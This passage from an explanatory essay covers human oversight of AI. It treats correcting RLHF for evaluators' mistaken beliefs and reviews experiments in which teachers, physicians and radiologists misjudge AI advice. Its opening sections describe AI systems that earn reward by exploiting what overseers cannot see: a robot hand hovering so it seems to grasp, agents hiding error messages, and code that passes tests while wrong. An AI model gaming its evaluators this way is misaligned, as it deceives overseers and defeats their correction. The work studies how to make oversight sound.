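If a designer knows what the evaluator believed, he can correct for her mistakes. In the robot example, he enters b₁ = 1 for the hovering clip because he knows she thought the hand was holding the ball. She gave that clip 10 points and gave 0 to a clip of the hand resting on the table. The only difference she perceived between the clips was a grasp, so he credits the 10 points to grasping and sets w₁ to 10. He then calculates the true values from what really happened and finds that hovering is worth 0 and a real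 grasp would be worth 10, even though neither clip contains one.

This works only if he has a reliable record of both what happened and what she believed. In a simulation, the computer has the position of the hand, but elsewhere somebody has to find out what happened.

Lang and colleagues tested a similar correction on four versions of their software tasks, using simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training led to the wrong behaviour in all four. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three, including the two in which the evaluator misread an empty log. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck.

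### What the feedback leaves open

Even if an evaluator's beliefs are fully known, her feedback may not reveal everything she wants. Suppose she judges computer programs, and for each one she believes either that it passes its tests and its code is correct, or that neither is true. If she scores programs 10 points higher when she believes both, the weights she gives to passing the tests and to being correct must add up to 10. They could be 2 and 8, 8 and 2, or even 12 and −2.

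The difference matters once the system writes a program that passes the tests but is wrong. That program is worth 2 with the first pair of weights, 8 with the second, and 12 with the third, which is more than a working program is worth. The designer can't find out which pair is right by collecting more ratings of the same kind. He needs a case in which the evaluator holds one of her two beliefs but not the other, such as a program that passes its tests but that she can see is wrong.

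Lang and Forré call what the evaluator's feedback leaves undetermined the ambiguity. It vanishes when the model of her beliefs is complete, meaning that any two sets of weights that fit all her possible feedback also give the same true value to everything the system could do. The model can be complete even when her beliefs are wrong. The robot's evaluator is mistaken about hovering, yet her feedback is enough to work out how much she values a grasp. An evaluator who makes very few mistakes can still leave a dangerous ambiguity. If it never occurs to her that a program might contain a security hole, her feedback can't reveal how much she would mind one.

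Completeness also doesn't require the designer to identify every weight. If passing the tests and being correct always went together, he would only need to know that the weights sum to 10.

Ambiguity can also arise when one log fits two events. In another of Lang and colleagues' software tasks, the log of a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had set error messages to be hidden. Suppose the evaluator thinks it 70 percent likely that the messages were visible, and her feedback gives the log a value of 5. Success could be worth 5 in both cases, or it could be worth 2 with messages visible and 12 with them hidden, since 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 is also 5. A designer who inferred the second pair of values would train the agent to hide error messages. Lang and colleagues give an example in which a wrong guess of this kind leads to worse behaviour than ignoring the evaluator's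 beliefs.

### Who supplies the model of her beliefs

Ordinary RLHF already models the evaluator's beliefs, by assuming they are always correct. In the notation above, it sets every b equal to the corresponding f. The practical question is whether a designer can find a better model.

The designer can't learn what the evaluator believes from her ratings alone. A rating of 10 for hovering is equally consistent with an evaluator who likes grasping and thinks she saw it, and one who sees perfectly and likes hovering. Lang and colleagues point out that researchers can't learn both a person's values and how she turns them into choices from the same data without further assumptions. The designer needs separate evidence about her beliefs. He could ask her whether the hand was holding the ball, but asking about every clip would use up much of the time that quick comparisons save, and the question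 may make her look again.

Writing the beliefs down by hand is hard too, because they differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every event in a complex system. Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement with an idea they call covering. A designer's model covers the evaluator's if, for any values she might hold, a single set of weights in his model gives both those values and the feedback her model would give. His list of features can be longer than hers or divided up differently. If his model covers hers and is complete, her feedback is still enough to recover what she values.

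These two conditions are hard to meet together. A designer who is unsure what the evaluator cares about can add features until the list is sure to include everything that matters to her. But if the evaluator's beliefs never separate an added feature from the others, her feedback can't determine that feature's weight.

Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad collections of data. Such a model would have to represent the things the evaluator cares about and, separately, predict what she believes from what she has seen. A model that had learned her mistake from human writing, and so also mistook hovering for grasping, would not be useful. They support this possible approach with theory, so experiments are needed to find out whether existing models can meet these requirements.

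### When the model of her beliefs is wrong

Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, but their proof covers only cases without ambiguity. The error in the values is at most the error in the assumed beliefs, times the overall size of the values, times a factor that can be very large and depends on how well the evaluator's beliefs tell different behaviours apart.

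Suppose the evaluator of computer programs has true weights of 2 for passing the tests and 8 for being correct, but is now sometimes more sure of one than the other. She gives 10 to a program that she is sure passes its tests and is correct. She gives 9.2 to another that she is sure passes its tests but is only 90 percent sure is correct. If the designer knows how sure she was, he divides the drop of 0.8 by the missing 10 percent and gets the correct weight of 8. If he thinks she was 95 percent sure, he divides the same drop by 5 percent and gets 16. The two weights must add up to 10, so he gets −6 for passing the tests and wrongly concludes that she dislikes programs that pass.

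Now suppose she was only 10 percent sure that the second program was correct, and so gave it 2.8. If the designer thinks she was 15 percent sure, he is again off by five percentage points, but his estimates are about 8.5 and 1.5, close to the truth. A rough idea of her beliefs is enough when he has cases about which her beliefs clearly differ. Without such cases, his estimates can be badly wrong even if he has a good idea of what she believes.

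A designer can also mistake an evaluator's values for a false belief. If the Greek teacher who worried about a pupil's early marriage raised that pupil's mark, the designer might assume that she had misread the answer sheet, and train the grading program to ignore what she was trying to do. A designer who can dismiss any unwelcome rating as a mistake has much power over what the system learns. This is another reason to ask evaluators what they believed instead of guessing it from their ratings.

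The weights may be less stable than the formulas assume. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. Some of this variation may be noise or disagreement between people, which more data or separate models could handle. But the paper suggests that people may also have no real preference about routine replies, and that their ratings can depend on the order of the items or on what is on their minds. A model of beliefs can't recover weights the evaluator doesn't have. The paper proposes asking people to rate the same items again, which would at least show where their answers are inconsistent.

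Designers can also try to correct the evaluator's mistaken belief instead of modeling it. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from people who see everything, and letting evaluators question the system about what it did. Another way to get better feedback is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. For the robot hand, OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could judge depth. This was far simpler than modeling their beliefs, but it required someone to notice first that the hand wasn't holding anything.

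## Experiments that change only what the overseer is told about the source

Experiments can isolate the effect of an overseer's belief by showing everyone the same output and telling a randomly chosen group that an AI produced it and the rest that it came from a person or an ordinary test. If the groups' decisions differ, the description caused the difference, although it may have changed more than one belief.

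### A wrong mark from a colleague or a program

In an experiment by Goulas and colleagues, Greek teachers each saw an exercise in their own subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of the right and wrong answers. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI system had. The researchers also varied the quality of the work at random. One version deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The other had only one right answer out of five and deserved a 2, so the 5 was too generous.

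They then measured the gap between the teacher's own mark and the deserved one. A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| The 5 was | Deserved mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

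For harsh marks, the gap was 22 percent larger under the AI label after adjusting for the teachers' age, education, subject, county and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14 percent. By either measure, the label accounts for only a small part of the uncorrected error. Teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh mark still ended up 1.4 points from the right answer on average, even with the list in front of them.

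For generous marks, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate is imprecise and its interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that when they analysed both scenarios together, the label's effect differed significantly between them. This is better evidence of an asymmetry than finding a significant effect in one scenario but not in the other. The teachers' general tendency to raise marks also complicates the comparison. As an article in Silicon Canals points out, raising a harsh 5 moves it towards the deserved 8, but raising a generous 5 moves it further from the deserved 2.

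Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) may not have originally planned to test for this asymmetry. The public part of their study's registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, describes 600 teachers in two groups and a plan to compare how closely each group followed the first grader's mark. It does not mention harsh and generous versions, though the private part may. If the two adjusted estimates are weighted equally, the AI label moved teachers' marks only about 0.1 points closer to the suggested 5 overall. The harsh result therefore needs replication more than its p-value of 0.003 might suggest.

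The headline of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* greatly overstates the result. The effect appeared only for harsh marks, and the teachers said they trusted the AI less than they trusted a colleague.

### How teachers could distrust the AI and still defer to it

After entering their marks, the teachers rated the grader's ability, intent, reasoning, responsibility and fairness. They rated the AI below the colleague in both scenarios. The differences were largest in the generous scenario, at around 2 points on a scale from −5 to +5. On the same scale, the teachers averaged −1.03 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.33 for whether this would be ethical. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told the news site PsyPost that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant" (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading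 mistakes*).

Part of the explanation may be that many teachers objected to AI grading for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. About three quarters of the written reservations were moral, mainly that AI can't take a pupil's circumstances into account. One teacher called AI "fair and accurate in science subjects" but not suited to the humanities. A teacher can believe that a program shouldn't grade children and still expect it to add up their points correctly. But the teachers also rated this AI's ability below the colleague's, so their objections were not purely moral.

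Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a grader look competent. They support this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. They attribute 73 percent of the effect on harsh marks to the grader's perceived ability and 47 percent to its perceived responsibility. The shares total more than 100 percent because the researchers estimated them separately, and teachers who rated a grader highly on one quality tended to rate it highly on the others.

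Goulas and colleagues' explanation of the 73 percent conflicts with the ability ratings they report. They say that the AI label raised the grader's perceived ability, and that teachers who thought the grader more able corrected it less. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when the mark was harsh. The mediation estimate multiplies the label's effect on the rating by the rating's relationship with the gap, so it is positive when both are positive or both are negative. If the AI label lowered the ability rating, then teachers who thought less of the grader must have left more of its error in place, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation. Teachers also gave the ratings after their marks, so the ratings can't show what led to those marks.

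The ratings suggest another possibility. Teachers' opinions of the colleague changed with the direction of the mark, while their opinions of the AI did not. They rated the colleague as more able than the AI, but by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh, so the harsh mark seems to have lowered their opinion of the colleague. Perhaps teachers thought that a colleague who gave such good work a 5 had been careless or unkind, while a program that did so was just applying its rules. In that case, the colleague's label encouraged teachers to correct the mark, and the AI's label may have had no effect. The experiment can't settle this because no group saw the 5 without a source.

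The experiment can rule out some other explanations. Both groups had the same list of right and wrong answers, so the error was equally easy to see in both. If teachers deferred to AI in general, they should also have deferred to its generous marks. There was no sign that they did, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out such deference.

A mistaken belief about how often the AI errs doesn't explain much by itself either. By the override rule, such a belief matters when the overseer is unsure whether the output is wrong. A teacher who read the list and counted two points per right answer had no such doubt. If she kept the 5 anyway, she may have assumed that the AI had a reason she couldn't see, or been unwilling to overrule it. If she didn't read the list carefully, the label may have affected her attention. The study recorded only her final mark and her opinions of the grader,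 which aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

### The same accuracy under two names

Doctors in Denmark reacted to an AI label in the opposite way. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, gave 372 primary care physicians six imaginary patients who might have a bacterial urinary tract infection. For each patient, the physicians estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, then saw a positive or negative result and answered both questions again. For 193 physicians, the result came from a dipstick, a quick urine test they use routinely. For the other 179, it came from an AI tool that predicted what a laboratory would find.

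The researchers stated that both sources would be positive for 80 percent of infected patients and negative for 60 percent of uninfected ones. A positive result therefore doubles the odds of infection, and a negative one divides them by three. A physician who starts with a 50 percent estimate of the chance of infection should raise it to 67 percent after a positive result and lower it to 25 percent after a negative one, whichever source she reads about.

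Physicians moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points (41 percent) less after an AI result. Much of the difference came from physicians who hardly responded. With the AI, 34 percent changed their estimates by less than three points in most cases, compared with 7 percent with the dipstick. Before the researchers gave them any figures, the physicians put the dipstick's accuracy at 76 percent for infected patients and 50 percent for uninfected ones, slightly below the stated values.

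Physicians might have had a good reason to discount the AI. It used the patient's medical history, some of which they had already considered in their first estimates, so its result may not have been entirely new evidence. The second part of the experiment makes it unlikely that many physicians were reasoning this way. Everyone in that part saw an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. Huang and colleagues told some physicians that the AI had already used the dipstick result and told others that it had not. The first group had less independent evidence and should have changed their estimates less, but both groups changed them by about the same amount. This is the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe in their model, and it persisted when physicians knew about the overlap. It also affected treatment. In comparable cases, physicians prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often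 after a positive AI result and a redundant positive dipstick as after the AI result alone.

Physicians also misread the AI's negative results. Under both labels, a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one, since it cuts the odds of infection to a third while a positive result only doubles them. Physicians took this into account with the dipstick but treated the AI's positive and negative results as equally strong. Even those who used the AI responded too little to its negative results, though they responded to its positive results as strongly as to a positive dipstick. After a negative result, physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a prescription if the result came from the AI. Huang and colleagues think the cause is training, because doctors learn that this kind of dipstick is good at ruling out infections but had no such rule of thumb for a new tool. If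 so, telling overseers a system's accuracy isn't enough, because they may know the figures and still not know what a particular output implies.

The two experiments disagree partly because the teachers compared the AI with a fallible colleague, while the physicians compared it with a test they had used for years. People could hold the same beliefs about AI in both experiments and still defer to it more than to the colleague and less than to the test.

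The order of events may also matter. Teachers saw the AI's mark before they chose their own, whereas physicians had committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's result. If an AI label makes people reluctant to change an existing answer, teachers would keep the AI's mark and physicians would keep their own estimate. But this doesn't explain the generous marks, which teachers changed about as much under either label.

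In both cases where the label had a clear effect, the effect was harmful. Teachers corrected a visibly wrong AI less, and physicians made too little use of a moderately informative one. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight, and on average performed no better with them. That experiment varied the information radiologists received, so it did not test labels, but it makes it less likely that the Danish result was peculiar to imaginary patients and dipsticks.

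### Does knowing about AI help?

The Greek experiment suggests that the people who seem best prepared to oversee AI may defer to it most. For harsh marks, the AI label widened the gap by 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.49 among those who rated their technological literacy highly, and 0.53 among humanities teachers. The effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those with lower technological literacy, and science and mathematics teachers. These subgroup estimates are uncertain, so some of the differences between groups may be due to chance.

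The teachers rated their own technological literacy, and the median rating was 4 out of 5. A high score therefore reflects confidence more than knowledge of how AI systems fail.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied participants' knowledge of AI more directly, with 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestions were worded the same for both advisers and were randomly right or wrong.

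People who scored lowest on an index of AI background switched their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with more background, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The technically confident teachers could be close to the group with the highest switching rate, comfortable with technology but unfamiliar with its typical mistakes. Goulas and colleagues divided teachers into only two groups by literacy, so they could not have seen a fall among the most knowledgeable.

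This reconciliation is plausible, but the evidence for the curve is weaker than it looks. Knowledge makes up only one fifth of the index, and the two knowledge questions were so hard that only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both fully correctly. The rest of the index reflects whether people had heard about AI, used it or written computer code. Switching is also a poor measure of over-reliance when some of the advice is right. People at the top of the index may have rejected bad advice more often, or they may have just listened less. AI knowledge was also not randomly assigned, so the most knowledgeable people may differ from the others in other ways that affect how they take advice. In Denmark, physicians at clinics that made more use of video and email consultations were more likely to use the AI tool, but familiarity with generative AI made no clear difference.

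The AI label could help or hurt an adviser's credibility, depending on what people were told about the adviser's preparation. They switched more often for the human analyst than for the AI when told the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", but more often for the AI when told it was still being tested. People's experience of their own ability also had a small effect. Each additional correct answer in five practice rounds was associated with about one percentage point less switching after AI advice, although better players would also have had fewer mistakes to change.

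Training might give overseers knowledge that confidence does not. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Their instruction in AI and in making decisions with serious consequences could explain the result. But they had also chosen a military career, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They took part in May 2025, at least two years after all or nearly all of the public's results had been collected, and many people first used chatbots in that interval. Comparing trained and untrained cadets in the same year would be a more convincing test of training.

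### Warnings before use

Researchers can also keep the AI label and change what people expect of the AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified samples with help from a biased AI. One group had learned beforehand that the AI could make mistakes. As the title indicates, the warning reduced how much participants adopted the AI's bias.

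At the end, 93 percent of the warned group and 82 percent of the unwarned group said they had noticed errors. Those who had noticed any estimated that the AI was wrong 24.4 percent of the time in the warned group and 20.5 percent in the unwarned group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This comparison leaves out everyone who noticed no errors, and more of them were in the unwarned group, so it doesn't establish that the warning made people more alert without changing their beliefs about the error rate. If they would all have answered zero, the averages become about 22.7 and 16.7 percent, and the difference grows by about half. The participants gave these answers after the task, so the figures also reflect what they saw during it. Also asking for an estimate before the first sample would show what the warning itself had changed.

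### What else a label can change

People can believe that something came from an AI and still judge it no differently. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which political messages changed readers' views of policies by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labels attributing the messages to AI or to a human expert made no difference to this effect, although most participants believed the labels. The participants had no duty to check anything, so the result doesn't carry over directly to overseers.

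A label can also affect what people do without affecting their beliefs about accuracy. Suppose a teacher thinks that the school will answer for any mark its software gives, but that she and her colleague would share the blame for their own marks. She may leave the software's mark alone even if she is sure it is wrong. Goulas and colleagues asked how responsible the grader seemed, which doesn't show how responsible the teacher felt for her own decision. They propose varying an AI's record of accuracy and the rules on accountability in future experiments. Varying these independently would help separate the effects of beliefs about accuracy from those of beliefs about blame. None of the Danish physicians mentioned liability when explaining whether they had used the AI's result, but Denmark compensates injured patients without blaming individual doctors. Physicians in the United States might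 well have mentioned it.

The teachers' marks also had no real stakes, because no pupil received them. Each teacher gave just one mark on a labelled exercise, and half of the teachers finished the whole survey in 7.2 minutes or less. A teacher might read the list more carefully if her mark affected a real pupil, or might skip it if she had thirty exercises to mark. In October 2025 the same researchers registered a further trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad. The Danish physicians judged several patients each, but they never found out whether the AI had been right about any of them, so they could not learn whether their scepticism was justified.

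## Experiments on whether overseers revise their beliefs

An overseer who checks the same system every day should be better able than the Danish physicians to learn how reliable it is. If she thinks it errs once in fifty outputs when it errs once in five, she ought to correct that belief within a few weeks.

To correct for trusting a system too much, an overseer has to notice its errors, conclude from them that it is less reliable than she thought, and then override it more often. But she may overlook the errors, or put them down to bad luck or her own poor judgement. She may also decide that the system is unreliable and still go along with it, because she can't tell which outputs are wrong. In each case the log will contain too few overrides. A clearer display might help an overseer who overlooks errors, but not one who sees them and blames herself.

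### An AI that got steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, made an AI less accurate while people were using it. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was correct on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

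The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI but worse than physicians working without it.

When the researchers asked about the experiment afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the AI had changed, 18 said it had got worse. The second figure may be too high, since a direct question can prompt people to report a change they hadn't noticed.

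The task gave the physicians no feedback on their answers, so their only signs of the AI's decline were how often they disagreed with it and, in the last block, the mismatched pictures. Suppose a physician classifies 75 percent of sounds correctly on her own, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's. She would disagree with it about 3 times in the first block, 4 or 5 times in the second, 5 in the third, and 7 or 8 in the last. The change over the first three blocks is easy to miss. The last block gives much stronger evidence, because seven disagreements in ten are about 24 times as likely if the AI is guessing as if it is 96 percent accurate.

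But a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. If this physician believes the 96 percent figure, then after a first disagreement she should put the chance that the AI is wrong at only 11 percent, so it is sensible to doubt herself at that point. If she is 99 percent sure about a particular sound, the same calculation gives 80 percent. This may explain why cardiologists who had more confidence in AI tools needed more confidence in their own diagnosis before they would disregard the AI, a result that Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) call paradoxical. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, which does harm only when the confidence in the AI is misplaced.

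Some physicians in the heart-sound experiment seem to have wrongly blamed themselves instead of the AI. Among those who classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, confidence in that first classification fell over the four blocks, although its accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led physicians to question their own judgement. They also report that confidence fell sooner than trust in the system, but this comparison is weak. By the last block, confidence after the AI's advice and trust in the AI had both fallen by a little over a third of a point on five-point scales. Trust ratings varied more from person to person, so a fall in trust would take longer to become statistically detectable. The level of trust is better evidence, since it still averaged 3.03, where 3 means neutral, in the block in which the AI was always wrong.

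### Right answers given up

Half the physicians classified each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation. The researchers expected this to help, because someone who has already worked out an answer should recognise a bad recommendation more easily. In the last block, however, this group got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The experiment doesn't establish that judging first does harm, but it suggests that any benefit in that block was small.

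From the second block on, the judge-first group's first answers were more accurate than their final ones. Participants had often classified the sound correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer, so a failure to hear the murmur can't explain the drop. Either they didn't realize that the AI had become unreliable, or they realized it and didn't act on it. Comparing the accuracy of the 18 who said they noticed the AI's decline with that of the other 30 would help distinguish these possibilities.

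Emely Rosbach and colleagues measured how often wrong AI advice overturned initially correct judgements in an experiment with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. These reversals occurred at a rate of 7 percent, even though the AI improved the experts' performance overall. An organisation that tracked only average accuracy would have missed them. An AI that is rarely wrong gives experts few chances to abandon a correct answer, so the 7 percent isn't a general measure of how suggestible experts are.

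### Feedback that contradicts the AI

Overseers might learn more if they saw what happened after each decision. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians this feedback in two online experiments. Participants treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict how well the drug would work, because its effectiveness was the same in both groups.

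| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| Share treated, "high" and "low" patients | 89% and 56% | 78% and 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "high" and "low" (0 to 100) | 69.5 and 51 | 67.6 and 47.2 |
| Correct effectiveness | 50 for both | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, the best policy was to treat everyone. The average physician left 13 of the 30 "low" patients untreated, which meant about 7 fewer recoveries than if she had treated them all. In the second experiment, physicians still rated the drug as more effective for "high" patients. They also believed that a useless drug worked, giving it almost the same average rating as the drug that did work.

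The physicians' own decisions made the labels look more accurate than they were. From the averages in the first experiment, a typical physician saw about 19 of her 30 "high" patients recover but only 14 of the "low" ones. The "high" patients recovered more often because she had given more of them the drug, but anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the AI was right. To discover the mistake, she had to compare the two groups' treated patients with each other, and their untreated patients likewise. In the second experiment, equal numbers recovered in both groups, but a typical physician treated so many of the "high" patients that she saw only six or seven go without the drug, which gave her little evidence that they would have recovered anyway. An employer who rejects every applicant a hiring program ranks low has a similar problem, because the employer gets feedback only on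 people the program favoured.

Following the labels was reasonable at first, since physicians knew nothing else about the patients and nobody had told them that the AI was experimental. The share treated is an average over all 60 patients, including those early decisions. The effectiveness ratings are better evidence of a failure to learn because physicians gave them at the end. Even at the end, physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability 3.65 out of 5. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how often they gave the drug, so a survey of attitudes would not have identified the physicians whom the labels influenced most.

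The experiments can't show that the labels were persuasive because they came from an AI. They had no comparison group that saw labels from a doctor, and Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users with a classification not presented as an AI's. The participants reported being physicians themselves, and no real patient depended on their choices. A doctor at work would know more about each patient, which might help her recognize misleading labels, but she might also have to wait months for an outcome.

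### How radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own

An overseer can have a fairly accurate opinion of a system and still use its outputs badly. For example, in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but access to it did not improve their average performance.

The experiment involved 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw a patient's chest X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's estimate of how likely various abnormalities were, or with both. They estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or a follow-up. The researchers judged these answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test. To see how the AI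 changed a person's mind, they had 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Another 35 read 50 patients' X-rays first without the AI and then with it.

The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. In odds form, their model is

odds with the AI = (AI's evidence)ᵇ × (own odds)ᵈ

where the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction multiplies the odds of an abnormality. The ideal reasoner has b and d both equal to 1. A lower b means that the person responds too little to the AI, and a lower d means that she gives too little weight to what she thought before. In the version that fits best, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88.

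Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 20 percent likely, and the AI provides new evidence that should multiply the odds by 9. The correct probability is then 69 percent, but with the estimated weights she arrives at only 34 percent. She gives the AI too little influence compared with her own reading.

The AI failed to help because radiologists double counted evidence. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Adjusting too little toward the prediction would not explain the failure by itself, because someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the ideal answer than she started.

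Suppose that 10 percent of all patients have an abnormality, but 30 percent of those with a certain faint shadow on the X-ray have it. The radiologist sees the shadow and estimates 30 percent, and the AI reports 30 percent based on the same shadow. The report adds no new information, so she should stay at 30 percent. If she treats it as independent, she will take it as evidence for the abnormality because 30 percent is higher than the 10 percent rate among all patients. Giving the report full weight would raise her estimate to 62 percent. With the weights from the experiment, her estimate rises to 40 percent, so underweighting the AI reduces the error from double counting but doesn't eliminate it.

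She can even revise her estimate in the wrong direction. If she had read the shadow as 45 percent likely, the AI's 30 percent would be a reason to lower her estimate, provided it reads shadows about as well as she does. But 30 is still higher than 10, so she raises her estimate to 54. Similarly, when the AI was unsure and gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists reported higher probabilities with it than without it, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

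Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a radiologist who makes this mistake adjusts their answer in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of assessments. In those cases, the radiologists' answers were on average 4.2 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict with the AI than without it. In another 25 percent, where the model predicts a move in the right direction without overshooting, their answers were 9.5 points closer. In the remaining cases, about half, they could overshoot, and their answers were 3.2 points further away. Across all assessments, these gains and losses almost cancel out.

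How much radiologists underweight the AI depends on the model. If the researchers assume instead that radiologists allow for the overlap, b rises to 0.53, still far below the weight radiologists give their own judgement. The researchers did not preregister the comparison between models, but it gives the same result when they include all the abnormalities for which the AI made predictions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, reports that earlier work also found that people give AI too little weight.

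Distrust is unlikely to explain much of this. The radiologists had learned how the AI performed compared with other radiologists and had seen its output for 50 example patients. In a survey at the end, only 16 percent thought the AI was inaccurate. The radiologists also knew that it used only the X-ray, which is what they needed to know to avoid double counting. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of what the AI's predictions meant. They report that in later analyses of the same data, experience and unassisted accuracy did not reliably predict who benefited from the AI, but radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gained more.

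### Habits formed while the system is right

These experiments lasted a few sessions at most. Over a longer period, an overseer may form a habit of relying on a system before she encounters its first serious error. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers, or both. A later essay on this research, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), reports that people relied more over time on assistance that gave direct answers, and that this reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors when the system began to give wrong guidance.

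This failure differs from the one in the radiology experiment. A person who has stopped working out the answer herself has nothing to compare with the AI's answer, so she no longer sees the disagreements that could have warned her. Her belief that the system is reliable may have been true when she formed it, but it also led her to stop doing the work that would show her when it stops being true. Instructions leave more of that work to her, so she may still be able to find out, even if they take longer.

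Radiologists in one hospital system came to rely more on an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used the system's records to follow nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as the AI was introduced. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as carefully. Patient deaths did not change, but deaths are too coarse a measure to tell these explanations apart. That would require an independent check of the flags that radiologists rejected early on and accepted later. Some radiologists rejected half of all flags and others hardly any. Differences in skill alone would not easily explain this gap if experience had given them all an accurate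 view of the AI.

### When errors are rare

People who search images tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In one experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, a task similar to screening luggage. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

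The two main explanations are that searchers who seldom find anything give up sooner on each picture and that they want stronger evidence before they report a target. Wanting stronger evidence can be sensible. By the override threshold, an overseer who correctly believes that a system seldom errs should let more mildly suspicious outputs pass, so a higher share of missed errors doesn't prove that she has a false belief. Giving up early is more dangerous because she may never see the evidence.

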